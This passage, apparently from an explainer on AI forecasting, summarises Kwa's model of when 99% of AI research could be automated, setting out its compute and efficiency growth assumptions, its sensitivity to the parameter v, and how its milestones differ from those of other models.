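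Kwa assumed that in January 2026 efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. That is close to the other current estimates, but Kwa attributes much more of the growth to efficiency. Compute growth slows after 2029, from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Efficiency in the model depends on labor and compute, so it grows more slowly when compute growth slows and faster as automation increases. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

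Most of the uncertainty in the formula comes from 1/v. To go from 50% to 99% automation, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. At a constant 13-fold a year, that growth takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years. With a middle value of 1/v, it takes five years, and lowering the growth rate to 10.7-fold a year adds only about five months.

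In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, too, the date depends most on v and on how quickly further efficiency improvements get harder to find. The other parameters have modest effects. The median moves past 2036 only when both of the main parameters are set to pessimistic values. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, calls the inputs educated guesses, and doesn't put much weight on the exact year.

These models also forecast different milestones. An automated coder could arrive years before AI can do 99% of AI research, and Davidson's full automation covers every job in the economy, including physical work. A date of 2028 from one model and 2032 from another may therefore describe the same future. Either model is difficult to test against the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025.
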